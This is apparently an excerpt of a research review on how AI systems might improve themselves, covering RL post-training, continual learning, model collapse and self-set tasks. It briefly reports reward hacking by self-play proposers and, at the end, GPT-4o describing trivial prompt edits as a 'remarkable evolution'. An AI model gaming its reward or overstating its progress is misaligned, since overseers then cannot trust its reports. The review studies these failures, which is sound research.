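*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites ProRL (2025), a reply to Yue which argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can let a model solve some problems that its base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Such evidence counts against the idea that the base model sets a fixed limit on what training can achieve. But when a model's pretraining data is undisclosed, researchers cannot easily tell whether training created a skill or uncovered one that the base model used extremely rarely.

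### Improvement under meaningless rewards

Surprising evidence for amplification comes from rewards that don't depend on whether the answer is right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
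| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing: rewards came at random | 21.4 points |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 points |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of what it needed for this gain. Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, mostly stayed the same or got worse under random and wrong-answer rewards.

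Shao and colleagues found a habit that might account for the difference. Qwen2.5-Math often reasoned by writing Python code, although it could not run the code. Before training, it did so in 65 per cent of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. After training with any of the meaningless rewards, it wrote code in about 90 per cent of its answers or more. This increase in code-writing can explain only part of the gain in accuracy. The starting figures imply an overall accuracy of about 49 per cent. If the model had written code in every answer and such answers had remained 60.9 per cent accurate, its overall accuracy would have risen by less than 12 points.

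It is still unclear how random rewards can favour any habit, since on average they should strengthen a behaviour as often as they weaken it. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one training step can change the model. Clipping blocks some changes and not others, so the random effects no longer cancel out and can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

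Memorised test problems are another possible explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), researchers showed models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8 per cent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards prompt the model to retrieve stored answers. Consistent with this, Shao and colleagues found that the gains from such rewards largely disappeared on competition problems written after the models' training data ended, where correct rewards had a clear advantage. *Checking the Checkers* also describes a third account, which attributes the gains to the model's general strength and disputes that clipping has a strong enough effect to explain them. The paper treats the question as open.

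*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) separates the effect of the model from the effect of the attempts it learns from. It compares two versions of the same OLMo-2 model, one from the end of pretraining and one that had gone through a further stage of training. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, yet the later version improved more, so the difference must have come from their earlier training.

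These results give reason for caution about experiments that use only Qwen models, because an improvement may have little to do with the method being tested. They weaken Gandhi's study less, because its puzzles used random numbers and its main result was that Llama improved after learning the habits. The results also don't show that reinforcement learning can only amplify skills a model already has. A model may improve with a meaningless reward because it has unused skills, and still learn something new from a reward that tracks success.

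### New procedures from old parts

Strengthening old skills can produce something that looks new. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90 per cent, it will succeed about 35 per cent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at small tasks it can already solve, which lets it complete longer lines of reasoning that the base model could not.

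Abdulsalam and colleagues tested this idea with a small model pretrained on text they had generated. The text showed strings of letters changing one rule at a time. For example, one rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another replace "bc" with "a", so that "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter and earned a reward for ending on the right one. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time took more steps than the model had room to write, so it could solve them only by finding shortcuts that were absent from the pretraining text, such as going straight from "bae" to "a".

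With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. The reward did not require each step to be valid, so the model could have earned it with false shortcuts. But the researchers could check every step against the rules, and they found that the trained model relied increasingly on valid steps.

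Abdulsalam and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions. This brought quick gains that soon levelled off, and it did not work as well as reinforcement learning. A correct solution can contain a bad step that happened to do no harm, and a model trained to copy the solution learns that step too. Their reinforcement learning method compared successes with failures on the same problem. If a bad step appeared in half of the successes but three-quarters of the failures, training would make it less common.

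The new shortcuts appeared reliably only if the pretraining text had often shown several reductions in a row. When a control text contained as many reductions but fewer in a row, the shortcuts failed to develop properly. The model did not need to have seen the finished strategy, but it did need practice with the kind of sequence it could build one from.

The same approach worked with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on simplifying logical circuits. Researchers taught it single steps in made-up symbols and then used reinforcement learning. With 16 attempts each, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the single-step method. It had rarely solved such problems before, even with 1,024 attempts. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that nobody had shown it and that its training had never required. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and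 RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), another controlled study, likewise found real gains only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but still within reach.

These findings may not extend to a habit such as backtracking, because a shortcut joins steps that the model already takes, while backtracking means abandoning a step. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to think that training can teach it. The paper treats reasoning as finding a path through a network. A model that imitates only the shortest paths sees no examples of turning back, so it may not learn what to do after a wrong turn. If it learns from its own attempts instead, it takes many wrong turns and can learn to return from them efficiently. Similarly, Gandhi and colleagues found little backtracking in mathematical web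 pages, perhaps because people usually leave the dead ends out of the solutions they publish. However, the theory covers a much simpler setting than language, and the paper tests it only on artificial networks.

### What would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would combine Gandhi's habits with Abdulsalam's control over pretraining. Researchers would pretrain two models on text that differed only in whether it showed verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. The models would need equal skill at arithmetic, or whatever else the tasks required, so that a difference in knowledge could not explain the results. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers would sample the model pretrained on text without the habits perhaps a million times. If a habit never appeared, its true rate would probably be below about three in a million.

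Both models would then go through the same reinforcement learning on several kinds of task, with no outside examples. The run would have to be long, because in Abdulsalam's small model shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 rounds of training and did not overtake the single-step rules until about 12,500. Rounds in different experiments are not directly comparable, but Gandhi's 250 steps may have been too few for Llama to discover much.

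If the model that started with few of the habits kept pace with the other model without ever using them, the habits would not be necessary. If it lagged until the habits appeared and then caught up, a system would need them but could acquire them through training. If it levelled off while the other model kept improving, that would be good evidence that the habits must come first, at least with that much training. Researchers could strengthen this evidence by adding the habits to the stalled model and checking whether it then improved, as Llama did. They should also penalise the habits in the other model throughout its training, because it may have them without needing them to keep improving.

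## Can a system turn what it reads into lasting ability?

A model needs knowledge as well as good reasoning habits to use it. Pretraining gives a model much of the common knowledge that Cyc's staff entered by hand, because knowing facts helps it predict text. It is an open question whether a model can read a new document after pretraining and retain what it learns.

### Three kinds of reading

Pretraining gives a model wide knowledge but takes an enormous amount of text. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) point out in *Synthetic continued pretraining* that a 13-year-old has learned from fewer than 100 million tokens, while leading open models of the time trained on 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. A model may need to see a fact in hundreds or thousands of different forms to learn it, so pretraining works poorly for facts that only a few documents mention.

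A model can also use a document after a single reading if the document is in its context, the text available to it while it answers. GPT-4 correctly answered 51.3 per cent of questions about a set of obscure articles and stories from memory, but 86.1 per cent with the relevant text in its context. However, the weights don't change, so the model loses this knowledge when the document leaves the context.

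The remaining option is to study the document, which means training on it until the weights hold its contents and the model can answer without it.

### Why rereading teaches so little

The simplest way for a model to study a document is to continue training on it. Yang and colleagues tried this with 265 articles and short books, totalling about 1.3 million tokens. Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, correctly answered 39.5 per cent of four-choice questions about the texts before this training, and a smaller share afterwards.

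Such training teaches a model to predict the exact words of a document, but a question may put the same fact in a different order. A model that has learned to complete "The bridge was the work of Ada Holt" may still fail when someone asks what Ada Holt built. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. Yang and colleagues suspect that heavy training on a narrow set of texts may also damage a model's general command of English.

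Their remedy, a method called EntiGraph, was to restate the texts in many forms before training on them. A language model first lists the people, places and ideas in a document. With the document in its context, it then writes about how each pair and each group of three are related. A document with 30 such items has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so even a short text yields plenty of varied material.

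EntiGraph expanded the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, and training on these raised Llama's score to 56.2 per cent. Training on simple paraphrases helped much less. When the researchers instead gave the original model a search tool that put relevant passages in its context, it scored 60.4 per cent, so training produced about 80 per cent of the improvement that search did. Combining training and search raised the score to 62.6 per cent.

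A model can learn from restatements that add no new facts, because they can spell out connections the source leaves implicit. Suppose an article says that Ann works for Ben and, much later, that Ben works for Carla. A model trained on the article may learn both facts without connecting Ann to Carla, but EntiGraph can generate text that states the connection. In the researchers' mathematical model of EntiGraph, accuracy levels off once the new text has stated everything that follows from the source. More restating will not connect Dan to the others if the article contains no link between them.

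*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) includes this method, but in the experiment Llama relied on GPT-4, a much stronger model, to write its study material, so it was not teaching itself. GPT-4's existing knowledge cannot explain the whole gain, since Llama's final score was higher than GPT-4's own score from memory.

### Letting the model choose how to study

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model decide how to restate each document. The model proposed several ways to study the text, such as putting events on a timeline, making up quiz questions or linking a new fact to an older one. It then applied each strategy separately and trained on the results. In one version, the researchers also told the model what kind of test to expect.

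They tested this version on Llama 3.1 8B with obscure questions answered in Wikipedia and with questions about companies' financial reports. Each method that restated the documents produced about 4 billion words.

| What the model studied | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| The documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
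| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| Nothing, but with the document in its context | 65.9% | 44.4% |

On the Wikipedia questions, studying the documents in advance worked as well as having them in the context. The model scored 63.3 per cent without the hint about the test, so the hint made little difference. Variety seems to have mattered more than covering the test answers. Lin and colleagues found that the question-and-answer material covered the most answers but was more repetitive and taught the model less.

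Active Reading also worked at least as well when the model wrote its own study material as when a larger model wrote it. Llama 8B scored 66.3 per cent after studying its own text and 62.3 per cent after studying text from Llama 70B. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model may learn best from material close to what it already understands. If so, a system would not need a stronger model to write its study material, as long as someone gave it useful documents to start from.

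The Wikipedia documents in this test made up about 0.1 per cent of the encyclopedia. When the researchers added up to 16 times as many other articles, the score fell substantially. The model often confused related facts. For example, when asked who won an award in 2010, one version named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. The score recovered after the researchers made each training step about 30 times larger and mixed in much more ordinary pretraining text.

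They then applied the method to all of Wikipedia, producing a trillion tokens of study material. Their model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5 per cent on SimpleQA, a broader set of obscure questions. The original 8B model scored 7.3 per cent and a Llama model 50 times its size scored 17.1 per cent. But WikiExpert trained on 8 trillion tokens in total, counting repeats and ordinary text, more than half the 15 trillion that Yang and colleagues give for pretraining a leading open model. A system can study an encyclopedia this way, but the training takes too much compute to repeat every week.

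### SEAL: rewarding material that helps

Active Reading does not check whether a particular way of studying worked. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a system that includes this check. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads a short passage and writes a list of its implications, called a "self-edit". A training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the list. The copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing the passage, and its score measures how useful the list was.

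For each of 50 passages, the researchers tested five lists and kept the one that led to the best answers. They then fine-tuned the original model to write lists like the ones they had kept, and repeated the process once. This rewarded the model for writing good study material rather than for answering questions. They tested the fine-tuned model on 200 new passages, which it studied either one at a time or all together.

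| Study material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL's lists of implications worked better than those from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. But the instructions mattered about as much as the training. The untrained model scored 49.4 per cent when asked to rewrite a passage in several ways, which was more than SEAL had achieved with its lists. Training with the new instruction raised this to 55.6 per cent. Across five instructions, training added 2.5 to 11.4 points.

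This comes close to McCarthy's third feature, because SEAL improves how the model learns as well as what it knows. But the gains shrank after two rounds, and the researchers did not test whether a model that had studied many passages learned the next one faster. Training was also slow, as each round required 750 separate updates and took about six hours on two high-end processors. Every training passage also needed ready-made questions, so people had already decided what was worth knowing in each one.

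*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, including its scaffold. There are so many possible programs that the paper, like SEAL, limits the model to producing training data and settings.

Most of these experiments test recall, which is only part of ability. On the financial questions, which included reasoning, Active Reading worked much less well than giving the model the document. Zweiger and colleagues tested something closer to a skill by having a small Llama model choose how to train itself on visual puzzles. Its choices led to the right answer 72.5 per cent of the time after reinforcement learning, compared with 20 per cent before. But the test used only eight puzzles, the researchers already knew the model could solve them all with the right settings, and each update was made for a single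 puzzle. None of these studies shows a model reading a textbook and becoming permanently better at research.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A system that studies one document after another must also keep what it learned from the earlier ones. Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL a series of passages, updated the model after each, and retested it on all the earlier ones. Over eight updates, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined.

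Researchers call severe losses of this kind catastrophic forgetting. They happen because a neural network uses the same weights for many things. Fine-tuning changes those weights to reduce errors on new text, without penalizing errors on old text. The obvious remedy is to mix old examples into the new training, a method called replay, but a developer may no longer have the old data.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that a model can generate a substitute for its old training data. They trained a very small model to add numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort digits, and finally to add while keeping only the last three digits. With each new task, the model forgot the earlier ones. When they repeated the experiment but had the model write examples of the old tasks before each new one, and included these in the training, it forgot nothing.

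The method adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

total error = error on the new task + *λ* × change on the old material.

The second term measures how far the model's predictions have moved from its earlier ones, and *λ* sets the weight of that term. Marek and colleagues also used this method to teach Llama-3.2-1B a language for designing computer chips. They generated the replay text by giving the model only a start-of-document marker and letting it write from there. The model learned the new language and lost almost none of its general knowledge.

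Replay works only if the model has spare capacity. Marek and colleagues compared two small models, one trained on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. The first could improve in Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second was nearly full and could improve in Spanish only by losing some English. Estimates of capacity range from 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights would hold 2 to 4 gigabytes. A system that kept learning would eventually need more weights or have to choose what to forget.

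These were mostly small models learning one new task, whereas continual learning could involve thousands of updates. Methods that edit individual facts in a model's weights still work poorly over a long series of edits. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy dropped sharply within 50 successive edits, and with two fine-tuning methods it fell almost to zero by 250. Zweiger and colleagues had suggested limiting edits to the directions that least disturb old knowledge. *ForgetBench* (2026) tested AlphaEdit, a method of this kind, and found that models kept giving the edited answer to the original question but often failed when the question was reworded.

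### Is continual learning a precondition?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is a leading advocate of the view that AI needs continual learning, meaning the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skill while in use without losing what it learned before. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, published on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel (2025) called continual learning "a huge bottleneck". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Patel argued that companies were slow to use language models because the models lacked basic abilities, not because managers were too cautious. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, said in an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI was a decade away and that the remaining problems were tractable but difficult.

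Patel's main example, from his own work, is choosing clips from an interview. A model might do this fairly well, but it starts again each time, so he cannot help it improve over several months as he could with a human editor, who gradually learns what he and his audience like.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took the opposite view on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said that broad training and learning in context "may just be enough" for systems as capable as a large group of geniuses. He argued that a context of a million tokens holds as much as a person could read in days or weeks. He described learning in context as somewhat weaker and shorter-lived than a person's learning on the job, but thought training on longer contexts could extend it. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two. Amodei has a commercial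 interest in this forecast, although he was arguing that his company could succeed even if the forecast proved wrong.

The two also disagreed about programming. Amodei said that people who use Anthropic's coding agents rarely complain that the agents haven't worked at the company for a year. Patel replied that the code itself serves as a memory, and that few other jobs have anything like it. Amodei took this as support for his own view, because it means a model can read the code and learn in minutes what takes a new employee months.

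Whether context is enough depends partly on how much the system has to remember. Suppose an editor takes in 30,000 tokens of transcripts, notes and comments each working day. A million-token context would hold about 33 working days of this, and six months would need nearly 4 million tokens. Patel also pointed out that context lengths had grown little in the previous two years and that people report worse results when contexts get very long. Amodei attributed the worse results to models being used with longer contexts than they were trained on, and considered this an engineering problem.

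Written notes avoid some of this problem, because a system can look up only what it needs. The hyperagents and the system in *Recursa* improved this way without any change to their weights. But some knowledge is hard to write down. A person can note that an editor should cut long pauses, but may find it much harder to explain which pauses are funny. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) states the objection to notes in its title. *Position* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a system relies on its context and stored memories from day to day and updates its weights only occasionally. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes the field as moving from preventing forgetting in a single model towards deciding which abilities belong in the weights and which belong in external memory or skills.

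Some developers are betting on frequent weight updates. Jessy Lin, first author on the Active Reading study, has since co-founded Engram, which says on its website that its models are "always training". In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, she argues that models now need to get better at understanding new situations more than they need raw intelligence. She and the investors interviewing her stand to gain if she is right.

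Patel expects progress to be gradual. In December 2025 he predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Companies pay to train models in advance on particular tools, such as web browsers and spreadsheets. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is less sceptical about several of Patel's reasons for expecting slow progress.

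The dilemma is less persuasive for self-improvement. A system that improves AI needs only the skills that AI research requires, and training in advance could be enough if it covered them. Much of that research also consists of code, measurements and written reports, which provide the external memory that Patel says most jobs lack. Current models may therefore be able to help build their successors even if they would be poor long-term employees in many fields.

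Retraining also gives a company's models a form of lasting learning. One model produces code, data and experimental results, and the next can train on them. The series can therefore improve even if no single model learns while in use, just as science advances over many scientists' lifetimes. Continual learning would speed up this improvement, because a lesson from January may otherwise not reach the weights until the next model arrives, but it is not a precondition. It would become one if progress depended on skills that a model could gain only through long practice and could not pass on in its records.

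### Reading one's own output

A series of models that learn from one another's text runs a different risk, called model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on generated text degrade. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes this finding as a gradual loss of information about the real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) explains that this matters outside the laboratory because high-quality human text is running short, while generated text spreads online and ends up in later training sets.

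When each new model learns only from sentences the previous model wrote, rare things disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and each new model learns from 1,000 sentences. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of those sentences mentions the disease. If that happens, the next model and all later ones have no way to learn about it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the mathematical version, in which researchers repeatedly fit a bell curve to samples from the previous curve. The curve gets narrower until only one value remains.

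The best-known reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), argues that the early experiments threw away the real data after the first round, which developers have no reason to do. When researchers kept the original data and added each new batch of generated text to it, collapse did not occur.

The two sides partly mean different things by "collapse". *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* addresses errors that grow without limit. A model can avoid such errors and still end up worse than one trained only on real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* says this can happen when too much generated text accumulates. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites researchers who think keeping the old data only delays collapse, and that each round may need fresh real data.

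Researchers agree more about the extremes. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) distinguishes training only on the previous model's output from training on a mixture of real and generated text, and considers the mixture more realistic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026) treats collapse as inevitable when there is no real data. It says that even a small share of generated data can cause some collapse, and that stability depends on keeping enough real data. Researchers have not settled how much real data is enough.

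In the basic collapse experiments, each model is trained on a random sample of the previous model's output, with nothing to separate good text from bad. A self-improving system can do better if something outside the model adds information. AlphaProof learned mostly from its own proofs, but a proof checker had accepted them. WikiExpert learned from a trillion generated tokens, but it wrote them with Wikipedia articles in its context and also trained on an equal amount of ordinary text. Replay can safely use a model's unfiltered output because it aims only to keep the model as it was. Without outside information, a model that learns from its own text tends to lose coverage, and coverage is one of Schaul's conditions for self-improvement.

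### Testing whether lasting learning is required

Researchers could settle much of the dispute over continual learning by giving three copies of one agent the same long series of research tasks in an unfamiliar field. The copies would start with the same weights and have the same total computing power. One would keep notes and use a long context but never change its weights. Another would also train on its own records every night, with replay to limit forgetting. The third would keep notes and retrain every two months on everything it had recorded. The researchers would regularly test all three on new problems, including some requiring judgment that is hard to put into words, and on old ones to measure what each had forgotten.

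If the agent with fixed weights kept pace with the other two for a year or more, improvement in that field would not require lasting changes to the weights, at least over that period. If it levelled off while the other two kept improving, that would be good evidence that such changes were required. The researchers would then have to give the agent a longer context and a better way to search its notes, in case it had stalled only because it ran out of room for them. If only the agent that trained every night kept improving, Patel would have the better case, because neither notes nor periodic retraining would have replaced learning on the job.

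## Can a system set its own tasks and judge its own success?

The three agents in that experiment would learn in different ways, but researchers would choose their tasks and mark their work. People did the same for most of the systems described so far, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which practised on coding problems people had collected. If a system can practise only the tasks people think of and learn only from the tests they write, its progress depends on how long they can keep supplying both. Some researchers therefore think a system must create its own tasks and tests to keep improving.

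A self-improving system might choose its own exercises without choosing its overall aim or judging its own success. Similarly, a music student may choose which pieces to practise while a teacher sets the overall aim and an examiner marks the performance.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model on exercises it made up itself. The same model wrote coding problems as the proposer and tried to answer them as the solver.

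Each problem starts from a program, an input and the program's output. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest. For example, the program might sort a list of numbers and drop the smallest.

| Type of problem | What the solver sees | What it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input 3, 1, 2 | The output, which is 2, 3 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 2, 3 | Any input that gives this output, such as 1, 2, 3 |
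| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program that also works on inputs it has not seen |

For the first two types, the proposer looks at a few of its earlier problems and writes a program and an input that differ from them. The system then runs the program in Python and rejects the problem if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise it records the output, so nobody has to supply the right answer. For induction, the proposer writes new inputs and a description for an earlier program. The solver attempts the problems, the system checks its answers using Python, and reinforcement learning trains the model in both roles.

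The solver earns one point for a right answer. The proposer earns 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, or nothing if they all fail. This formula favours the hardest problems that the solver can still sometimes solve. With eight attempts, one success earns the proposer 0.875, four earn 0.5, and none or eight earn nothing. Zhao and colleagues wanted to favour problems of middling difficulty, because a solver learns little from a problem it always or never solves.

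The formula also measures difficulty, which is only a rough guide to how much the solver will learn. For example, a program might scramble its input thoroughly and then return one of four letters. It passes the checks because it always returns the same letter for the same input. A solver that can only guess will be right about a quarter of the time, so the proposer will usually earn a high reward for a useless exercise.

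Even so, the method worked well when Zhao and colleagues tested the models on mathematics and programming problems written by people and not used in this training.

| Starting model | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The 7B Coder model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-chosen examples. The Coder model's average in mathematics rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Llama gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 when it trained on human-chosen problems. Some of the Qwen models' gains may also owe little to the exercises, since Shao and colleagues got large gains from a related model with random rewards.

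In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer as it was. The ordinary 7B model still rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 under the full method, so about four-fifths of the gain came without any training in how to choose problems. Variety mattered more, because the score fell to 43.8 when the proposer was not shown its earlier problems.

The only practice problem people supplied was a trivial program that returned its input unchanged, and the model could have started without it. But people also supplied Python, the three types of problem, the instructions, the rewards and a model pretrained on a great deal of human text, and they chose the tests that showed the model had improved. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) removes the pretrained model too. It starts with two untrained networks, one of which writes programs while the other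 learns to predict their output. The paper presents this as an initial proof of concept.

### Keeping the tasks useful

A proposer that relies on its own knowledge may run out of useful questions. *Tool-R0* (2026), which used a similar method to teach models to use software tools, reports that such training often levels off near the limit of the model's existing knowledge. Its generator also wrote repetitive tasks unless the researchers specified details such as the subject and format. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes basing the questions on outside documents as a remedy. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) gives the example of SPICE, which retrieves passages of text and writes questions about them. This helps with Schaul's condition of broad experience, but the system then depends on somebody else's documents.

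The proposer may also learn to earn its reward without writing useful problems. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research that attributes the plateau in long training runs to this kind of reward hacking. According to a study that Chen and colleagues describe, a system that writes its own problems usually collapses if it trains on bad ones or if its rewards no longer match reality.

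Absolute Zero avoids some of these failures because Python can check its answers, but no such program can mark an essay. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that without a clear measure of success, a proposer cannot measure how difficult its tasks are. Its tasks may therefore swing between too easy and too hard for useful learning.

### Agents that choose their own goals

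Researchers studied self-set goals in robots and simulated worlds before they applied the idea to language models. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys this work. An autotelic agent, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal", sets its own goals and learns to reach them. Children's play inspired the idea. A child may decide to build a tower and can see whether it stands.

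Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact description of what the agent wants, paired with a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. For a robot arm, the description might be the position where a block should end up, and the function might measure how far the block is from that position. If the description is a sentence such as "put the cylinder in the drawer", the function can return yes or no.

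A fully autotelic agent has to learn how to describe goals, which descriptions make sense, which goal to try next and how to measure success. Most of the agents in the survey learned only some of this, because engineers had defined the possible goals and the rewards in advance. Many of the others could choose only goals that resembled outcomes they had already seen. A system called IMAGINE could set less familiar goals by recombining words from goals it knew. An agent that knows how to grow a blue plant and grasp a red ball, for example, could try to grasp a red plant.

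An agent can choose goals of medium difficulty, as Absolute Zero does, or goals that are novel. It can also choose goals by learning progress, meaning how much its success rate on a goal has changed recently. One version of this method in the survey multiplies the size of the change by the agent's current failure rate.

| Goal | Success rate before | Success rate now | Value of practising |
|---|---|---|---|
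| One the agent is learning | 20% | 40% | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| One it has nearly mastered | 70% | 90% | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| Calling a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| One it is forgetting | 80% | 40% | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |

The agent ignores the coin toss, for which Absolute Zero's formula would give a reward of about 0.5 every time. It also returns to skills it is losing. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes the result as a self-made curriculum, which starts with easy goals and moves to harder ones until the agent has mastered everything it can.

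An agent has to attempt each goal many times to measure its progress, which is impractical with thousands of goals. *MAGELLAN* (2025) reports that a language-model agent can learn to predict its progress instead, even on goals it has never tried. In a test environment called Little-Zoo, this agent mastered every goal, while earlier methods failed without extensive help from experts.

But learning progress does not show whether a skill is worth having, since an agent could spend years getting better at balancing blocks in new patterns. Colas and colleagues accept that people will have to judge whether an autotelic agent has learned anything valuable, partly by how interesting they find it. People also cannot assume that a language model will choose goals as they would. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared the two in a simple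 experiment and found that they selected goals differently.

### The metacognition argument

An agent that follows learning progress chooses what to learn, but people have usually decided in advance how it learns. In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that the agent must control both to keep improving across many fields. They divide metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, into knowing one's abilities and the ways to learn, planning what to learn and how, and evaluating whether the plan worked. For example, an athlete taking up a new sport may notice that she has stamina but lacks agility, plan her drills accordingly, and hire a coach when practising alone stops helping.

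They call this control intrinsic when the agent makes these decisions as it learns, even if people originally told it to. They argue that methods people have fixed in advance will not be enough, because a method that suits mathematics may not suit another field, and one that suits a weak learner may fail as the learner improves. As an example of the second problem, they cite the shrinking generation-verification gap that Song and colleagues measured.

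Liu and van der Schaar draw their evidence mainly from three earlier systems. STaR fine-tuned a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the right answer, but people decided everything else. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, kept track of what it could do, chose its next task and stored new skills as code. It did better than agents that followed plans from outside, including one that an expert had designed. Generative Agents simulated characters who reflected on their experiences and changed their plans. Liu and van der Schaar think the agents with more control over their learning made more lasting progress and developed more varied and novel abilities, though they call these observations preliminary.

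A sceptic could object that the three systems had very different jobs. Minecraft offers more variety than a set of mathematics problems, whoever chooses the tasks, and Generative Agents was never mainly about learning to solve problems. The comparison within Minecraft is better evidence, but it concerns only the choice of what to learn, because Voyager used the same learning method throughout. Liu and van der Schaar write that few systems, if any, revise how they learn as conditions change. Many systems have improved without doing so, so improvement in general doesn't require it. Lasting improvement may still require it, but three case studies cannot establish that.

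An agent that misjudges its own abilities will also make bad plans. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that language models often misjudge theirs, but note that people do too, and suggest training models to assess themselves better. They also propose testing agents more directly, by giving them an unfamiliar task and measuring how efficiently each one learns it.

### Judging one's own progress

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) shows what can happen when a model has to decide what counts as better. Six models each began with an empty system prompt. They could write a new prompt, test it in conversations, and then either adopt it or declare themselves finished. In a third of the 54 runs, the models were told to create a better version of themselves but not what "better" meant.

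The two Claude models declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, usually after a few rounds. GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds, and the model still did not declare itself finished. At round 50, GPT-4o described its new prompt as a "remarkable evolution", although it had kept the same eight sections and mostly swapped adjectives, such as "Dynamic" for "Adaptive".

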